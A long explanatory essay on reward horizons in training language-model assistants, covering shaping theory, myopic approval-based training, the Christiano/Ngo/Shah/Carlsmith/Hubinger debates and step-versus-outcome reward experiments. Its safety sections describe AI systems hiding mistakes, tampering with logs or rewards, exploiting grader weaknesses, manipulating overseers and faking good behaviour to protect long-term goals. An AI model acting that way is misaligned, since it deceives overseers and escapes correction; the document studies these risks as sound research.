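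A learner with a full horizon can fail in the same way if the trainer leaves out the final deduction that cancels the earlier bonus. If the run ended right after the patch with its potential still at 5, the patch would keep its score of 6. This is why *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026), citing earlier work by Grześ, requires the potential to be zero wherever an episode can end. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) points out that the discount in the bonus must also match the learner's discount.

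These conditions are hard to meet exactly in language model training. *TACO* (2026) gives tool-using assistants a step signal in the potential form. It estimates the potential by checking, partway through a run, what result the assistant would get. But it then applies GRPO's normalisation, which works on whole runs and groups of runs. The paper therefore uses the theorem to argue for the signal's form and doesn't claim a guarantee for the whole training process. *Length Value Model* (2026) adds that the standard guarantee no longer applies directly if the potential changes during training. Devlin and Kudenko extended the guarantee to changing potentials in 2012, but only if the value subtracted when the learner leaves a situation is the same as the value added when it entered.

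### Moving the problem into the score

The middle row of the table shows how a one-step learner can make a good long-term decision. If Q*(s, a) is the reward for action a plus the most the learner can expect to earn afterwards, then with no discounting

Q*(s, a) = r(s, a) + E[V*(s′)], where V*(s) is the highest Q*(s, a) available in s.

A greedy learner picks the action with the highest score at each step. If the scores are Q*, the best total it can expect at the start is V*(s₀). After one step it has collected r and can still expect V*(s′), and by the equation these add up to V*(s₀). The same holds at every later step, so the learner collects the best possible total. In patch-or-test, the scores are 1 for the patch and 3 for the tests, so the learner writes tests without counting any later reward.

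The scorer now has to predict the long-term effects of each step. Whoever scores the tests has to know that they will be worth 3 two steps later, and whoever scores step 7 of the migration has to foresee the billing run. A trained judge would probably have to learn this from final results, which brings back the difficulties described in the previous section. A person may already know it, which could save the assistant many failed migrations.

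It also matters whose future the score describes. If the judge estimates the chance of success given how the assistant currently behaves, the careful conversion script from the previous section scores 0, because the assistant would run it incorrectly. A greedy learner then avoids it. The script's score rises only after the assistant has learned to run it, so the trainer has to keep updating the scores and make sure the assistant sometimes tries the script. (Using this kind of value as the potential turns the expected shaped reward into the advantage, which is another way to see why Jia and colleagues could safely add advantages up.)

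### How small errors add up

Suppose every score is within ε of the true Q*. If the greedy learner picks action b when a is best, b's score must be at least as high as a's. At worst, the judge has overrated b by ε and underrated a by ε, so the learner loses at most 2ε at that step. The losses over the run are simply added together, because each one is measured from wherever the previous action led. Over H steps the learner can therefore lose up to

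2εH.

Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan (2021), in *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, use the same decomposition into losses per action.

The loss can be this large. Suppose each of the 40 steps offers a right action and a wrong one, and each wrong action lowers the final chance of success by 2 percentage points. A judge who underrates the right action by 1 point and overrates the wrong one by 1 point gives them equal scores, and few people reviewing a single step would notice errors that small. If the assistant then picks the wrong action at every step, the migration's chance of success falls from 100% to 20%.

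Most errors do less damage than this worst case. Overrating both actions by the same amount does no damage, because only the difference between them affects the choice. The judge can't cause a mistake when the true gap between the actions is more than 2ε. Keeping the time zones gave the migration a 70% chance of success, and dropping them gave it 20%, so a judge could be wrong by nearly 25 points about each option and still rank them correctly. The bound matters more for many close decisions with errors that lean the same way than for one obvious blunder.

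*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives a similar result for the discounted case, a 1994 bound by Singh and Yee. If a learner uses slightly wrong values, its loss is at most 2γ/(1 − γ) times the largest error. With γ = 0.99, the multiplier is 198.

Planning a few steps ahead before relying on estimated values reduces the loss caused by errors in those estimates. Efroni, Ghavamzadeh and Mannor (2019), in *Online Planning with Lookahead Policies*, studied a learner that plans h steps exactly and uses estimated values after that. Its long-run loss per episode is at most 2εH/h, where ε is the error in each value update, so planning only one step ahead gives a bound of 2εH. This bound requires an accurate model of those h steps. If the model is wrong, the bound grows roughly with H², and increasing h doesn't reduce it.

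### Shortening the horizon on purpose

So far a short horizon has looked like a compromise, but it can also produce a better policy when data is scarce.

Suppose that tests save 10 points later in one case out of 20 and nothing otherwise. They are worth 0.5 points on average, so the assistant should patch, which earns 1 point. A far-sighted learner has to estimate that average. After five attempts, there is a 23% chance that it has seen at least one 10-point saving, in which case it estimates that tests are worth at least 2 points and makes the wrong choice. The one-step learner ignores later savings and correctly patches. With 100 attempts, the far-sighted learner is wrong only about 1% of the time, so the one-step learner has almost no advantage. In the original example, where tests are worth 3 points, the one-step learner is wrong however much data it has.

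Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, worked this trade-off into a theorem. Their learner estimates from n samples per action what each action leads to, and then plans as if its estimates were correct. It plans with a discount factor γ, but they judge the resulting policy by a higher one, γ_eval. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, then with high probability the loss is at most

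[1/(1 − γ_eval) − 1/(1 − γ)] + [2/(1 − γ)²]·(estimation error),

where the estimation error shrinks like 1/√n. The first term is the cost of ignoring later rewards, and it falls to zero as γ approaches γ_eval. The second is the cost of trusting a rough model, and it rises with γ because a longer plan relies on more of the estimates. For γ_eval = 0.99:

| Planning discount γ | Cost of ignoring later rewards, at most | Multiplier on the estimation error |
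|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 98 | 8 |
| 0.9 | 90 | 200 |
| 0.99 | 0 | 20,000 |

Jiang and colleagues describe this as overfitting, the tendency of a flexible learner to fit accidents in its data. They hold the rewards fixed and count the policies that could be best under some version of how the task works. At γ = 0, if no two actions tie, the only such policy is to take the highest immediate reward. The set never shrinks as γ rises, and near γ = 1 it includes a large share of all possible policies. The estimation error includes the logarithm of this count, so a long horizon also increases the risk of overfitting.

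The bound is numerically very loose. No policy can lose more than 100 here, and with γ = 0.99 an estimation error of only 0.005 raises the bound to 100. Its shape is more useful and matches the experiments. Jiang and colleagues created 1,000 random tasks, each with 10 situations and 2 actions, and gave the learner between 5 and 50 short runs. The best planning discount averaged between about 0.4 and 0.65, far below 0.99, and rose with the amount of data. They saw a similar pattern in a larger planning problem with an accurate simulator but a limited number of simulated runs, where a medium planning depth did best and the best depth increased with the number of runs.

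Later work has refined the theory. Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020), in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, proved that for several common methods, lowering the discount factor is equivalent to adding an explicit penalty that restrains the learner's estimates. How much this helps depends on the amount and distribution of the data. Jiang, Singh and Tewari (2016), in *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, looked for features of a task that limit the harm from a short horizon. One is how much the choice of action affects the next situation, and if it has no effect, a one-step learner loses nothing.

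Lefebvre and Durand refined the 2015 bound by looking only at situations where the short-horizon and long-horizon policies disagree. Suppose a learner plans patch-or-test with γ = 0.6 and γ_eval = 0.99. The largest reward in this example is 3, so the first term in the 2015 bound allows a loss of up to 292.5, three times what it would allow for rewards up to 1. But the learner makes the right choice, so the term is zero in Lefebvre and Durand's version. Their full bound is tighter than the 2015 one when the learner's model is accurate enough. Their results also support shorter horizons when the learner can see only part of the situation, as when an assistant reads a database's error messages but not all of its records.

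These results concern small tasks and learners that plan with an explicit model. GRPO doesn't build one, so the formulas don't directly give a horizon for training language models. But GRPO also has to estimate the effect of one action from noisy later results, so a similar trade-off seems likely.

### Replacing the missing future with a guess

Lowering the discount treats distant rewards as if they were worth almost nothing. Cheng and colleagues instead fill the gap with a heuristic h(s), a guess at the total reward still to come from situation s. Their method uses a mixing number λ between 0 and 1, and trains on

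new reward = r + (1 − λ)·γ·h(next situation), with a new discount of λγ.

With λ = 1 this is the original problem. With λ = 0 the learner looks only one step ahead, and everything it knows about the future comes from the guess. (MONA also optimises over a short horizon and relies on an overseer's foresight for the rest.)

In patch-or-test with γ = 1 and λ = 0.5, a heuristic h of zero makes the tests worth 3 × 0.5² = 0.75, so the learner patches. If h instead correctly gives 3 after the tests and 0 after the patch, the tests are worth 3 again and the learner writes them. Cheng and colleagues proved that the final shortfall always splits into a bias from the heuristic and a regret from imperfect learning on the new problem. The bias is zero for every λ if h is the true best value, and adding a constant to h has no effect.

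A poor policy can still supply a good heuristic. In one example, a learner moves along a row of ten squares, and a small reward nearby can draw it away from the better direction. The values of a policy that moved at random made a good heuristic because they rose in the right direction, while the values of a short-sighted policy made a bad one, even though that policy earned more from the starting square.

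Cheng and colleagues also tested the method on five simulated robot tasks, with 30 repetitions. It generally learned faster than the standard method, but the gain was minor on one task, and on another it may have settled on a worse solution. Lowering the discount with h = 0 brought no further improvement, so the information in the heuristic mattered. Using the heuristic for potential-based bonuses, with the full horizon, did worse than using no bonuses. Cheng and colleagues attribute this partly to the changed scale of the rewards and partly to the bonuses not shortening the horizon. On a one-legged hopping robot, performance fell when they raised λ above 0.98, which suggests that the shorter horizon itself was helping.

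They intend the guess to be temporary, so their general recipe raises λ during training. The learner relies on the heuristic early on and increasingly on actual results later. This limits the damage from a bad heuristic if training runs long enough and somebody records those results.

### When the shorter horizon gives the better policy

Measured over the long horizon, a shorter horizon gives a better policy when the mistakes it causes do less harm than the estimation mistakes it prevents. It has a good chance of doing so if actions have little effect on later situations, as in Lefebvre and Durand's example of a recommender system whose current suggestions don't affect the results of future ones. The same is true if the step scores already include the later consequences, estimated to within half the gap between the best action and the next best.

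The migration doesn't meet the first condition, because the choice at step 7 changes everything the assistant works with afterwards. A short horizon can work there only if the scores reflect what will happen at the billing run. A trainer with few complete runs and an experienced engineer might reasonably start with the engineer's judgements. Starting with a naive judge's scores would probably be a mistake if the trainer had thousands of complete runs.

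A mild discount is less dangerous and can even be useful. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives an example in which several policies are equally successful but take different numbers of steps. If the discount factor is close enough to 1, the best policy is the one of these that takes the fewest steps.

Developers can choose the horizon by testing. Jiang and colleagues split the data into three parts, trained policies with several discount factors, and evaluated each policy over the full horizon on held-out data. At every data size, this method performed nearly as well as the best fixed discount factor for that size, and no single factor was best at all sizes. They warn that the evaluation can be biased when held-out data is scarce. A small sample can make the future look more predictable than it is, which may make a short-sighted policy look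 better than it should.

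## Arguments about whether short-horizon training is safer and sufficient

The worst result of a badly chosen horizon so far has been a damaged database, but many AI safety researchers worry about more serious problems. A system that has learned to plan far ahead for reward might hide its mistakes, gather resources it doesn't need for the job or resist correction, because each of these can bring it more reward later. Perhaps a system won't learn to do this if later consequences never count in training. Researchers have argued since 2014 about whether that is true and whether a system trained this way would be good enough to use.

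### Choosing what the overseer would approve of

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed approval-directed agents in December 2014, using the example of an AI system called Arthur and a human overseer called Hugh. Before each action, Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate every option if he considered it at length, then takes the one with the highest expected rating. In chess, Arthur plays the moves that Hugh would think good, which may not be the moves that win. Christiano accepted this drawback. An action has to look good to both Arthur and Hugh, so whichever of them is weaker limits the quality of the decisions.

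In return, he expected milder failures. If Hugh is bored and rates actions carelessly, Arthur does mediocre work, and Hugh soon notices unless he has also approved of actions that conceal the problem. By contrast, a system with a carelessly specified goal might pursue the wrong thing with all its ability and have a reason to hide this. Hugh also doesn't have to judge the whole future. He only has to be somewhat more capable than Arthur, so people could start with a weak system and strengthen it and its overseer together.

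The ratings still need to reflect how bad a mistake would be. In one of Christiano's examples, Arthur must decide whether to drive across a bridge that has a 1% chance of collapsing, and he expects Hugh to know whether it will. If Hugh gives 1 to the best action and 0 to all others, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99, so Arthur drives. If Hugh would instead give −1,000 for driving into a collapse, the expected rating falls to about −9, and Arthur takes another route.

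Arthur also has to predict Hugh's ratings correctly in unfamiliar situations. On the reference site Arbital, Christiano recorded an objection from Eliezer Yudkowsky, another AI safety researcher, that a system might learn from Hugh's ratings that he approves of whatever maximises some quantity, get that quantity slightly wrong, and then do something irreversible that Hugh would have hated. If Hugh did not survive the action, he could not correct the prediction that led to it.

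### Tasks with no result to wait for

Some tasks take too long for an overseer to see how one action turns out before rating the next. Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun of Ought, an organisation that was building an AI research assistant, made this problem central to their 2022 case for supervising process instead of outcomes. Their examples include forecasting the long-term effects of vaccines and choosing AI policy. Outcome data for such tasks is expensive or impossible to collect, but there is plenty of it for persuading people in short conversations or keeping them watching videos. Stuhlmüller and Byun wanted AI to help with the long-term tasks at least as much as with persuasion and engagement.

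One proposal is to break a long task into short ones that each make sense on their own, and to train the system on human demonstrations and ratings of those short tasks. To find out whether iron supplements would help someone, the system would clarify the question, search for studies, keep only trustworthy trials on similar people and summarise the results. The reader would trust the answer because of how the system reached it. Engineers similarly trusted the James Webb Space Telescope because they understood its parts and deployment plan, not because they had watched many similar telescopes succeed.

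Stuhlmüller and Byun's proposal is broader than step feedback. They wanted whole systems built from components whose roles people understand, but a developer can give step rewards to a single model that nobody understands.

The argument for training on short, checkable steps is strongest when no outcome is available. Nobody can score a forecast for 2055 until then, so a developer can train on that forecast now only by judging its reasoning. But those judgements can be wrong, and forecasters know which habits work largely because people compared earlier forecasts with results. Training on steps is also sufficient only if success on the steps carries over to the whole task, and Motwani and colleagues found that their model did much worse on chains of problems than expected from its success on single problems.

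Stuhlmüller and Byun also argue that training on outcomes can encourage cheating, because outcome measures record whether things seem good, and a capable system may find it easier to corrupt the measurement than to do the work. Evidence from 2026 supports the premise. The experiments in *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* placed models in four games with built-in weaknesses, such as a reward open to tampering, and the models often learned to exploit them. Some maintained or improved their ordinary task scores while cheating, so a developer watching only those scores would have missed it. The learned strategies carried over to other settings in limited ways. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026) attributes the misbehaviour of current systems mainly to poor grading of hard-to-check tasks during training.

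Both findings count against weak graders in general, including people who rate steps, because a plausible but wrong step can fool them too. The evidence favours step ratings only where people can judge a step more reliably than a result.

Stuhlmüller and Byun admitted that training a whole system on one overall measure almost always improves that measure. They hoped process-based systems could resist the pressure to train this way by having one component reject any change that blurred the roles of the others. A commenter on the forum version of Ought's essay asked why the people running the system would include such a rule when they too wanted better results. The commenter thought reusable components were more likely to survive because they spread the cost of training over many products. Zhang describes how developers later moved to rewarding reasoning models for final answers, which suggests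 that the pressure was real.

### Engineers and chief executives

Barak and Edelman argued in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022) that long-range planning probably gives AI little advantage. If so, developers lose little by not training for it. Barak and Edelman call a goal short-term if people can evaluate the result on its own merits, as with a bridge design or a piece of software, and long-term if it requires strategy over years and among many people. By this definition, the whole migration is short-term, even with 40 steps.

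Some people think short-horizon training is sufficient, mainly because the world is hard to predict. A sophisticated weather model is much better than a rule of thumb for the next few days, but its advantage shrinks as the forecast gets longer. They expect the same in business and politics, so they think AI would be far more useful as an engineer than as a chief executive. They conclude that people helped by short-term AI could compete with an AI that has long-term plans.

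They also cite Swedish army tests, in which doctors scored about 1.2 standard deviations above average and chief executives of large companies about 0.85. A commenter replied that companies select executives imperfectly, that experience matters as well as test scores, and that high pay suggests ability does make a difference. The Swedish data is weak evidence in any case, because it only compares people with one another, and a capable AI system could differ from all of them much more than they differ from each other.

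Barak and Edelman expected training to favour short horizons too, because a learner may almost never succeed at a long task. Motwani and colleagues found that practising on shorter tasks first can help. *KLong* (2026) describes training an assistant for tasks that can take more than 12 hours, by raising the time limit in stages and cutting off each attempt when its time runs out. Such tasks take much longer than a chat reply, but far less time than the years Barak and Edelman had in mind.

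An AI programmer could write a bad test, accepting a low score for it, so that its later code passes. Barak and Edelman thought this worry unfounded if training rewards each task separately. They compared it with a language model that could make its own text very predictable by writing "blah" endlessly. The first few "blahs" would score badly and the rest very well. GPT-3 didn't do this because it was trained to predict each next word of human text, not to maximize a total score over text it wrote itself. Barak and Edelman conceded in a footnote that training on short episodes might still produce long-term goals by accident, but they expected preventing this to be easier than aligning a system built to have such goals.

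One commenter described how developers might lengthen a model's horizon by accident. Suppose developers judge code by its first hour in use, and the model learns to write code that hides errors from the logs. A month later somebody notices, and the developers train the model against those examples. The model may learn not to tamper with logs, or it may learn only to avoid tampering that people would notice within a month. The effective horizon has grown from an hour to a month, though nobody asked for a long-term system. The commenter guessed a 40% chance that this kind of tampering would become a significant problem under the methods of the time.

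Others in the discussion expected companies to deal with such failures because the failures would cost them money, as a dishonest employee would. This is plausible for failures that hurt the company quickly. It is less reassuring when the cheapest repair removes only the visible symptom, or when outsiders bear most of the damage.

The commenter also doubted that people could rely on short-term AI for protection. If AI becomes better than people at short tasks, including security work, people will need it to contain other AI. Systems with similar training may share the same faults, so the AI used for protection could fail along with the systems it watches, or even join them. Barak proposed giving separate systems separate jobs and judging each by a measure people understand, such as how quickly a web page loads. The commenter compared this to lay people settling an argument between senior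 engineers at Amazon, and thought it would work only until the gap in ability between people and AI grew too large.

### An equivalent reward for every approval

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, argued in 2020 that myopic training makes the trainer's job much harder without a clear safety benefit, because trainers have to predict how well each action will turn out. People training a Go program on results only have to recognise a win, but to train it on approval they have to know how good each move is, which would have delayed AlphaGo by years. Similarly, a trainer using outcome feedback can wait for a client's reply to an email before deciding whether the email was good.

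His argument about safety is partly mathematical. Let M(s, a) be the overseer's approval of action a in situation s. A far-sighted learner has the same best behaviour as a myopic one trained on M if it receives the reward

R(s, a, s′) = M(s, a) − γ · max M(s′, a′),

where the maximum is over the actions available in the next situation. Moving the last term to the other side gives M = R + γ · max M. This is the previous section's equation for Q* with a discount added, so M is the Q* of this reward.

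In the patch-or-test example with γ = 1, suppose the overseer gives the patch an approval of 1, and gives 3 to writing tests and to each of the two steps that follow. The formula turns the three approvals on the test path into rewards of 3 − 3 = 0, 3 − 3 = 0 and 3 − 0 = 3, which are the original rewards. A learner trained on those rewards has to plan for the 3 that comes later. A myopic learner trained on the approvals has to predict an approval that already includes that later reward, and planning ahead is a good way to do that. A system can therefore still think about the long term when myopic training rewards it right after each step.

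Because the formula works for any approvals, even random ones, one participant in the discussion pointed out that it can't show that approval-trained systems will seek power. It only shows that switching to approval doesn't automatically prevent power-seeking, so the outcome depends on how the overseer decides her scores.

Ngo thought that an overseer who was good at judging plans would also be open to manipulation by them. He imagined a system that writes a bestselling novel, earning approval one paragraph at a time, and plans to put pro-AI propaganda in the later chapters. To judge the first paragraph, the overseer has to imagine the rest of the book, and the propaganda she imagines may sway her. If she can't foresee the book in that much detail, the propaganda won't affect her, but she also can't recognise a promising opening. Ngo doubted that overseers would often know enough to judge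 a plan without knowing enough to be manipulated by it.

This argument seems too pessimistic for much ordinary work. The engineer at step 7 of the migration can foresee that billing needs time zones without predicting the assistant's later code. The argument is stronger for work that succeeds by persuading people, where a judge can't separate the quality of the work from its effect on her.

### Shah on small errors

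Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, accepted that myopic training probably won't produce a system that thinks only about the present, but he disagreed about the effect of mistakes. He thought a small error in a long-run reward can incentivise catastrophic behaviour, while a small error in approval is unlikely to. He gave the example of a boat-racing game in which an AI system went round in circles because of a badly chosen reward. A person judging each action would not have approved of the circling.

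Whether this is right depends on what "small" means. If it means that every score is wrong by at most ε, the guarantees are the same. Over H steps, the approval-trained learner can lose up to 2εH, as in the previous section, and so can a learner that adds up H rewards.

Myopic training and training on later rewards lead to different behavior when a large reward error affects only a few situations. Suppose a bug gives the assistant 1,000 points at step 30 if the error log is empty. An assistant trained on later rewards can learn to delete the log at step 5, and to do whatever else gets it to step 30 with an empty log. Under myopic training, the reward for deleting the log at step 5 depends only on how the engineer rates that action. The assistant may still get the 1,000 points by chance, but training doesn't teach it to take earlier steps that lead to them.

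Ngo agreed that this difference exists for systems that can tamper with their own reward, but thought a system was very unlikely to discover by chance how to do this during training. The experiments in *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* make that less reassuring, although the researchers deliberately included weaknesses for the models to find, whereas a developer would try to remove them.

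Shah also suggested that the overseer could watch a whole run before rating each action in it, which Ngo called semi-myopia. Seeing more of the run tells the overseer more about each action's consequences, but if the first 20 actions together mislead her, she will approve all 20 and training will reinforce them. Shah agreed that anyone worried about manipulation over a certain number of actions should evaluate the run before it gets that far.

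What remained between them was mostly a disagreement about overseers. Ngo expected people to judge most actions by predicting their results, in which case it would be simpler to look at the results. Shah thought people often judge by habits and rules of thumb, and hoped that AI help could keep the overseer ahead of the system. In debate, for example, two AI systems argue in front of a judge, who learns from each about the faults of the other. (Farquhar and colleagues later tested myopic approval in their MONA experiments.)

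Ngo also said he would think myopic training more competitive if assigning credit over long tasks turned out to be a major bottleneck. Chen and colleagues now call credit assignment the central technical problem in training for long tasks. This somewhat strengthens the case for myopic training, but better algorithms may remove the bottleneck.

### Goals that outlast the episode

Joe Carlsmith discussed episode length in *Scheming AIs* (2023), his report on whether AI systems might behave well in training in order to gain power later. He was concerned with "beyond-episode goals", which are goals about what happens after the last consequence that training can reward or punish. If a score depends on what happens within a month, the episode lasts a month.

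Longer episodes don't directly reward goals that extend beyond the episode. A system that gave up reward during a month-long episode to improve distant galaxies in the year five trillion would get less reward, just as it would in a five-minute episode. But Carlsmith thought longer episodes would make these goals somewhat more likely, because the system would get more practice reasoning about distant consequences and become better at predicting them. He also had a vague intuition that a system trained to care about the next year might easily come to care about the indefinite future, though he admitted he couldn't justify it.

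A system can be dangerous even if its goals don't extend beyond the training episode. If an episode lasts a month, for example, a system that cares only about reward within that month still has a reason to help seize control of the scoring when the benefit would arrive before the month ends.

In Carlsmith's other case, which is closer to training on approval, a company wants more profit next year but can't run many year-long training episodes, so it may reward an assistant for actions that seem likely to raise next year's profit. If this works as intended, the company has deliberately given the assistant a goal that extends beyond the episode. How far ahead the assistant looks then depends on how far ahead the evaluator looks, whatever the episode's length. The evaluator is also guessing, and may be unable to tell a plan that makes the company successful from one that does so while harming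 other people, although the actual results after three years would show the difference. A far-sighted evaluator makes a short horizon work well, but could also bring back the long-term goals that the short horizon was meant to prevent. The assistant might instead learn just to please the evaluator, and Carlsmith left open which would happen.

Carlsmith expected strong commercial pressure towards long-term goals because customers want long-term results. Even safety training pushes models towards such goals, because a developer wants its model to refuse to help build a bomb that won't go off for ten years. But Carlsmith thought that much of the research needed to make AI safe, such as finding bugs and running short experiments, didn't require long-term goals.

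Carlsmith also argued that a short-horizon system could help with a long plan. Suppose somebody wants to make a billion dollars legally and ethically by the end of next year, and asks an AI system for one step at a time. The system optimises only for her immediate rating of each suggestion. If she can recognise good suggestions, even ones she couldn't have thought of, it gets the highest ratings by suggesting steps that lead to the billion. If bad suggestions can fool her, she will probably get plans that look good and fail, which is much better than getting plans designed to take power. He admitted that some important tasks may be too hard to check even one step at a time, and that training directly on long-term results might work better and win in the market.

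### Restatements from 2025 and 2026

In early 2024, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance that outcome-based training on long real-world tasks would be catastrophic at 20–25%. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), he still considered this the most worrying of the possibilities he had listed. A system that runs a business for years does better if it acquires resources and influence, so training on such tasks rewards acquiring them. He expected that enough of this training would produce coherent long-term goals, and that the system would then pretend to behave well to protect them. He thought developers had barely met this problem so far because they had done little training of this kind. He had become less worried that learning to predict text would by itself create a misaligned system, and lowered his estimate of that risk from 5–10% to 1–5%.

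A commenter doubted that long-horizon training would go so badly, because models are first trained on human writing and developers can teach them to accept correction before that training begins. The commenter added that developers can inspect a model's reasoning and internal activity as well as its results. Hubinger answered that if a task can't be done well without seeking resources and influence, every model that scores highly on it will seek them, whatever it learned before.

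A commenter on *OpenAI's myopia keeps causing alignment problems* (2026) defended short-sighted systems as a way to discover problems early. If a model hasn't learned to avoid cybercrime, the commenter would rather find out now, when it cheats clumsily for reward, than three years later, when a much more capable successor turns on people. This argument would hold even if short-horizon systems misbehaved more often, as long as people caught the misbehaviour early and it did limited damage. Another participant replied that suppressing a model's long-term values would teach it to hide them, and preferred to negotiate with it openly.

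### Which premises experiments could test

Ngo's formula is mathematics, so no experiment will overturn it. The rest of the dispute rests mostly on empirical premises.

| Premise | What would bear on it |
|---|---|
| Errors in approval do less damage than errors in reward | Put the same faults into both signals and compare the worst behaviour each produces |
| Overseers can judge actions before seeing results | Have experts rate steps in advance, then compare the ratings with what happened |
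| AI gains little from planning over years | Compare people using short-task assistants with autonomous systems on longer and longer projects |
| Longer episodes make beyond-episode goals more likely | Train otherwise identical models on episodes of different lengths, then test what they give up for later benefits |

The last is the hardest to test, because a model with hidden long-term goals would have a reason to behave normally in any test it recognised. Hubinger suggests deliberately creating misaligned models, known as model organisms, so that researchers know what they are looking for. In 2025 he thought it was just becoming possible to study the effects of long-horizon training this way.

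## Experiments comparing step rewards with end rewards

Researchers first compared the two kinds of feedback on school mathematics, where a program can check the final answer and a person can check each line of working. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind trained a 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems.

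One version learned only from final answers. It wrote 96 solutions to each problem, trained on those that reached the right answer, and repeated the process. Another learned to imitate complete solutions written by people. The two got almost the same share of final answers wrong, 23.5% and 22.3%. The first needed one to four tokens of human-written text per question, while the second needed hundreds.

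The models' reasoning differed more. For each model, raters checked 200 solutions with correct final answers for false steps. They found at least one in 19.8% of the solutions from the model trained on answers, and in 11.4% of those from the model trained on human working. In a problem about how many face masks somebody uses in two days, one model wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" but still reached the correct answer, 12, so a trainer who checked only the answer would give the solution full marks.

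The size of this gap is uncertain because the raters often disagreed. The rates are 7.9% and 4.8% if an error counts only when both raters saw it, and 31.7% and 18.0% if one rater is enough. The comparison also changes two things at once, since one model learned from its own attempts and the other from people's worked solutions. It therefore shows the benefit of human solutions rather than of step rewards.

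A second experiment came closer to isolating the effect of step rewards. Uesato and colleagues trained one scoring model on human judgements of the steps in 1,560 solutions, and another only on whether solutions reached the right answer. They then used each scoring model to train a solver. With the step-trained model, the solver wrote 96 versions of each line and kept the one with the highest score before writing the next. A line's score did not depend on what followed it, so this was an early example of myopic training. With the outcome-trained model, the solver wrote 96 whole solutions and kept the one with the highest score.

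The results were nearly equal when the scorer also helped choose the final answer from 96 attempts. The step-scored solver got 12.9% of answers wrong and the outcome-scored solver 12.7%. Of the solutions that reached the right answer, 3.8% and 3.4% respectively contained false steps. When each solver gave a single answer without help, the outcome-scored one did better. Its error rate fell from 41.1% to 31.2%, while the step-scored solver's fell from 41.1% to 34.4%.

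The outcome-trained scorer had in effect learned to check steps. Its predictions matched human step labels 85% of the time, but matched the final-answer labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a bad step is easier than working out the answer. They warn that this may be specific to mathematics, where a false step rarely helps to reach the right answer. In other tasks a bad action can raise the final score, for example when an assistant manipulates a user into reporting more satisfaction.

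### Choosing among many solutions

In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) used harder problems, from a dataset called MATH, and collected far more step labels. The solver, a model based on GPT-4, wrote up to 1,860 solutions to each problem, and a scoring model picked one. The researchers didn't train the solver with rewards, so their results show how well a scorer can choose solutions but not what a solver would learn from the scores.

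Contractors marked each step as positive, negative or neutral, stopping at the first mistake, and produced about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. Most of these solutions were wrong but convincing, because Lightman and colleagues picked ones that their current scorer rated highly. The new scorer learned to predict the labels and rated a whole solution by multiplying the probabilities that each step was correct. Ten steps at 95% give a score of 0.60, but if one of them falls to 10%, the score drops to 0.06.

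This scorer chose a solution with the right answer for 78.2% of 500 test problems. Lightman and colleagues also tried 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions to choose from for each. The step-trained scorer chose correctly on 72.9% of the questions and an outcome-trained scorer on 63.8%. Taking the most common answer was correct on 61.3%.

Those two scorers had learned from different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues ran a fairer comparison with smaller models. Their large step scorer, in place of the contractors, labelled one set of solutions in two ways, marking the steps and giving one verdict on the whole solution. A third set of labels came from checking the final answer. Step labels produced the best scorer at every amount of data tested. Since the large scorer supplied both the step labels and the verdicts, this is good evidence that knowing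 where a mistake occurred is useful. Training on the verdicts also worked better than training on the answer checks, because the large scorer rejected solutions that reached the right answer by luck.

Lightman and colleagues think the amount of data explains why the earlier study found a tie. In their own results, a few step labels worked about as well as many outcome labels, and step labels did better only when there were more step labels.

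Lightman and colleagues first had contractors label several possible next steps at each point in a solution. The solution then continued from a positive step, or from a neutral one if none was positive. Many solutions got stuck in long runs of neutral steps, which were reasonable but made hardly any progress, so the researchers switched to labelling solutions that the model had already finished. On longer tasks, an assistant rewarded only for avoiding mistakes could similarly learn to take reasonable steps that make little progress.

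They described their result as a "negative alignment tax", meaning that a safer method had also performed better. That is fair for choosing among finished solutions. A solver trained against the scorer would have many chances to find its mistakes and exploit them, which a fixed set of solutions can't do. (Marking working as correct or incorrect is also different from grading a model's private reasoning for good conduct, which has problems of its own.)

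### Step labels made from final answers

Few developers can pay for 800,000 human labels. *MM-PRM* (2025) describes a cheaper method from a system called Math-Shepherd. It completes the solution many times from each step and estimates the step's Q-value as the share of completions that reach the known answer. If six of eight do, the step scores 0.75. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) organised the completions as a tree search to label more steps.

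This saves people's time but takes a lot of computing. To label one 40-step migration with eight completions from each step, the assistant would take about 6,240 further steps, 156 times as many as in the original attempt. It would also need a copy of the database to restart from each time.

The information about correctness in automatic step labels comes entirely from final answers. An experiment that compares these labels with outcome rewards therefore compares two ways of using the same final results, and the step labels require much more computing.

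A step's score also depends on the model that completes the solution. Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, found that this makes some scores too high and others too low. A step with an arithmetic error gets a high score if the completing model usually corrects it. A correct step gets a low score if it leads to a part that the model can't do. *SCAN* (2025) likewise attributes the gap between automatic and human labels mainly to the limits of the completing model.

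*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) indicates how common these errors are. The researchers labelled 860,000 samples with completions and also asked a language model to find the mistakes. The two methods agreed on where the error was in only about 40% of the samples. A scorer trained on only those samples was clearly better at finding errors than one trained on all the completion labels, but the two were about equally good at choosing among whole solutions. Success at choosing, which was Lightman and colleagues' main test, is therefore weak evidence that a scorer can find the faulty step.

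Xie and colleagues argue that a step's correctness shouldn't depend on which model continues from it. This is clearly right for marking a proof but less clear for training an assistant. A step that the assistant can't follow up, like the careful conversion script in the earlier example, may be a bad choice for it at the moment.

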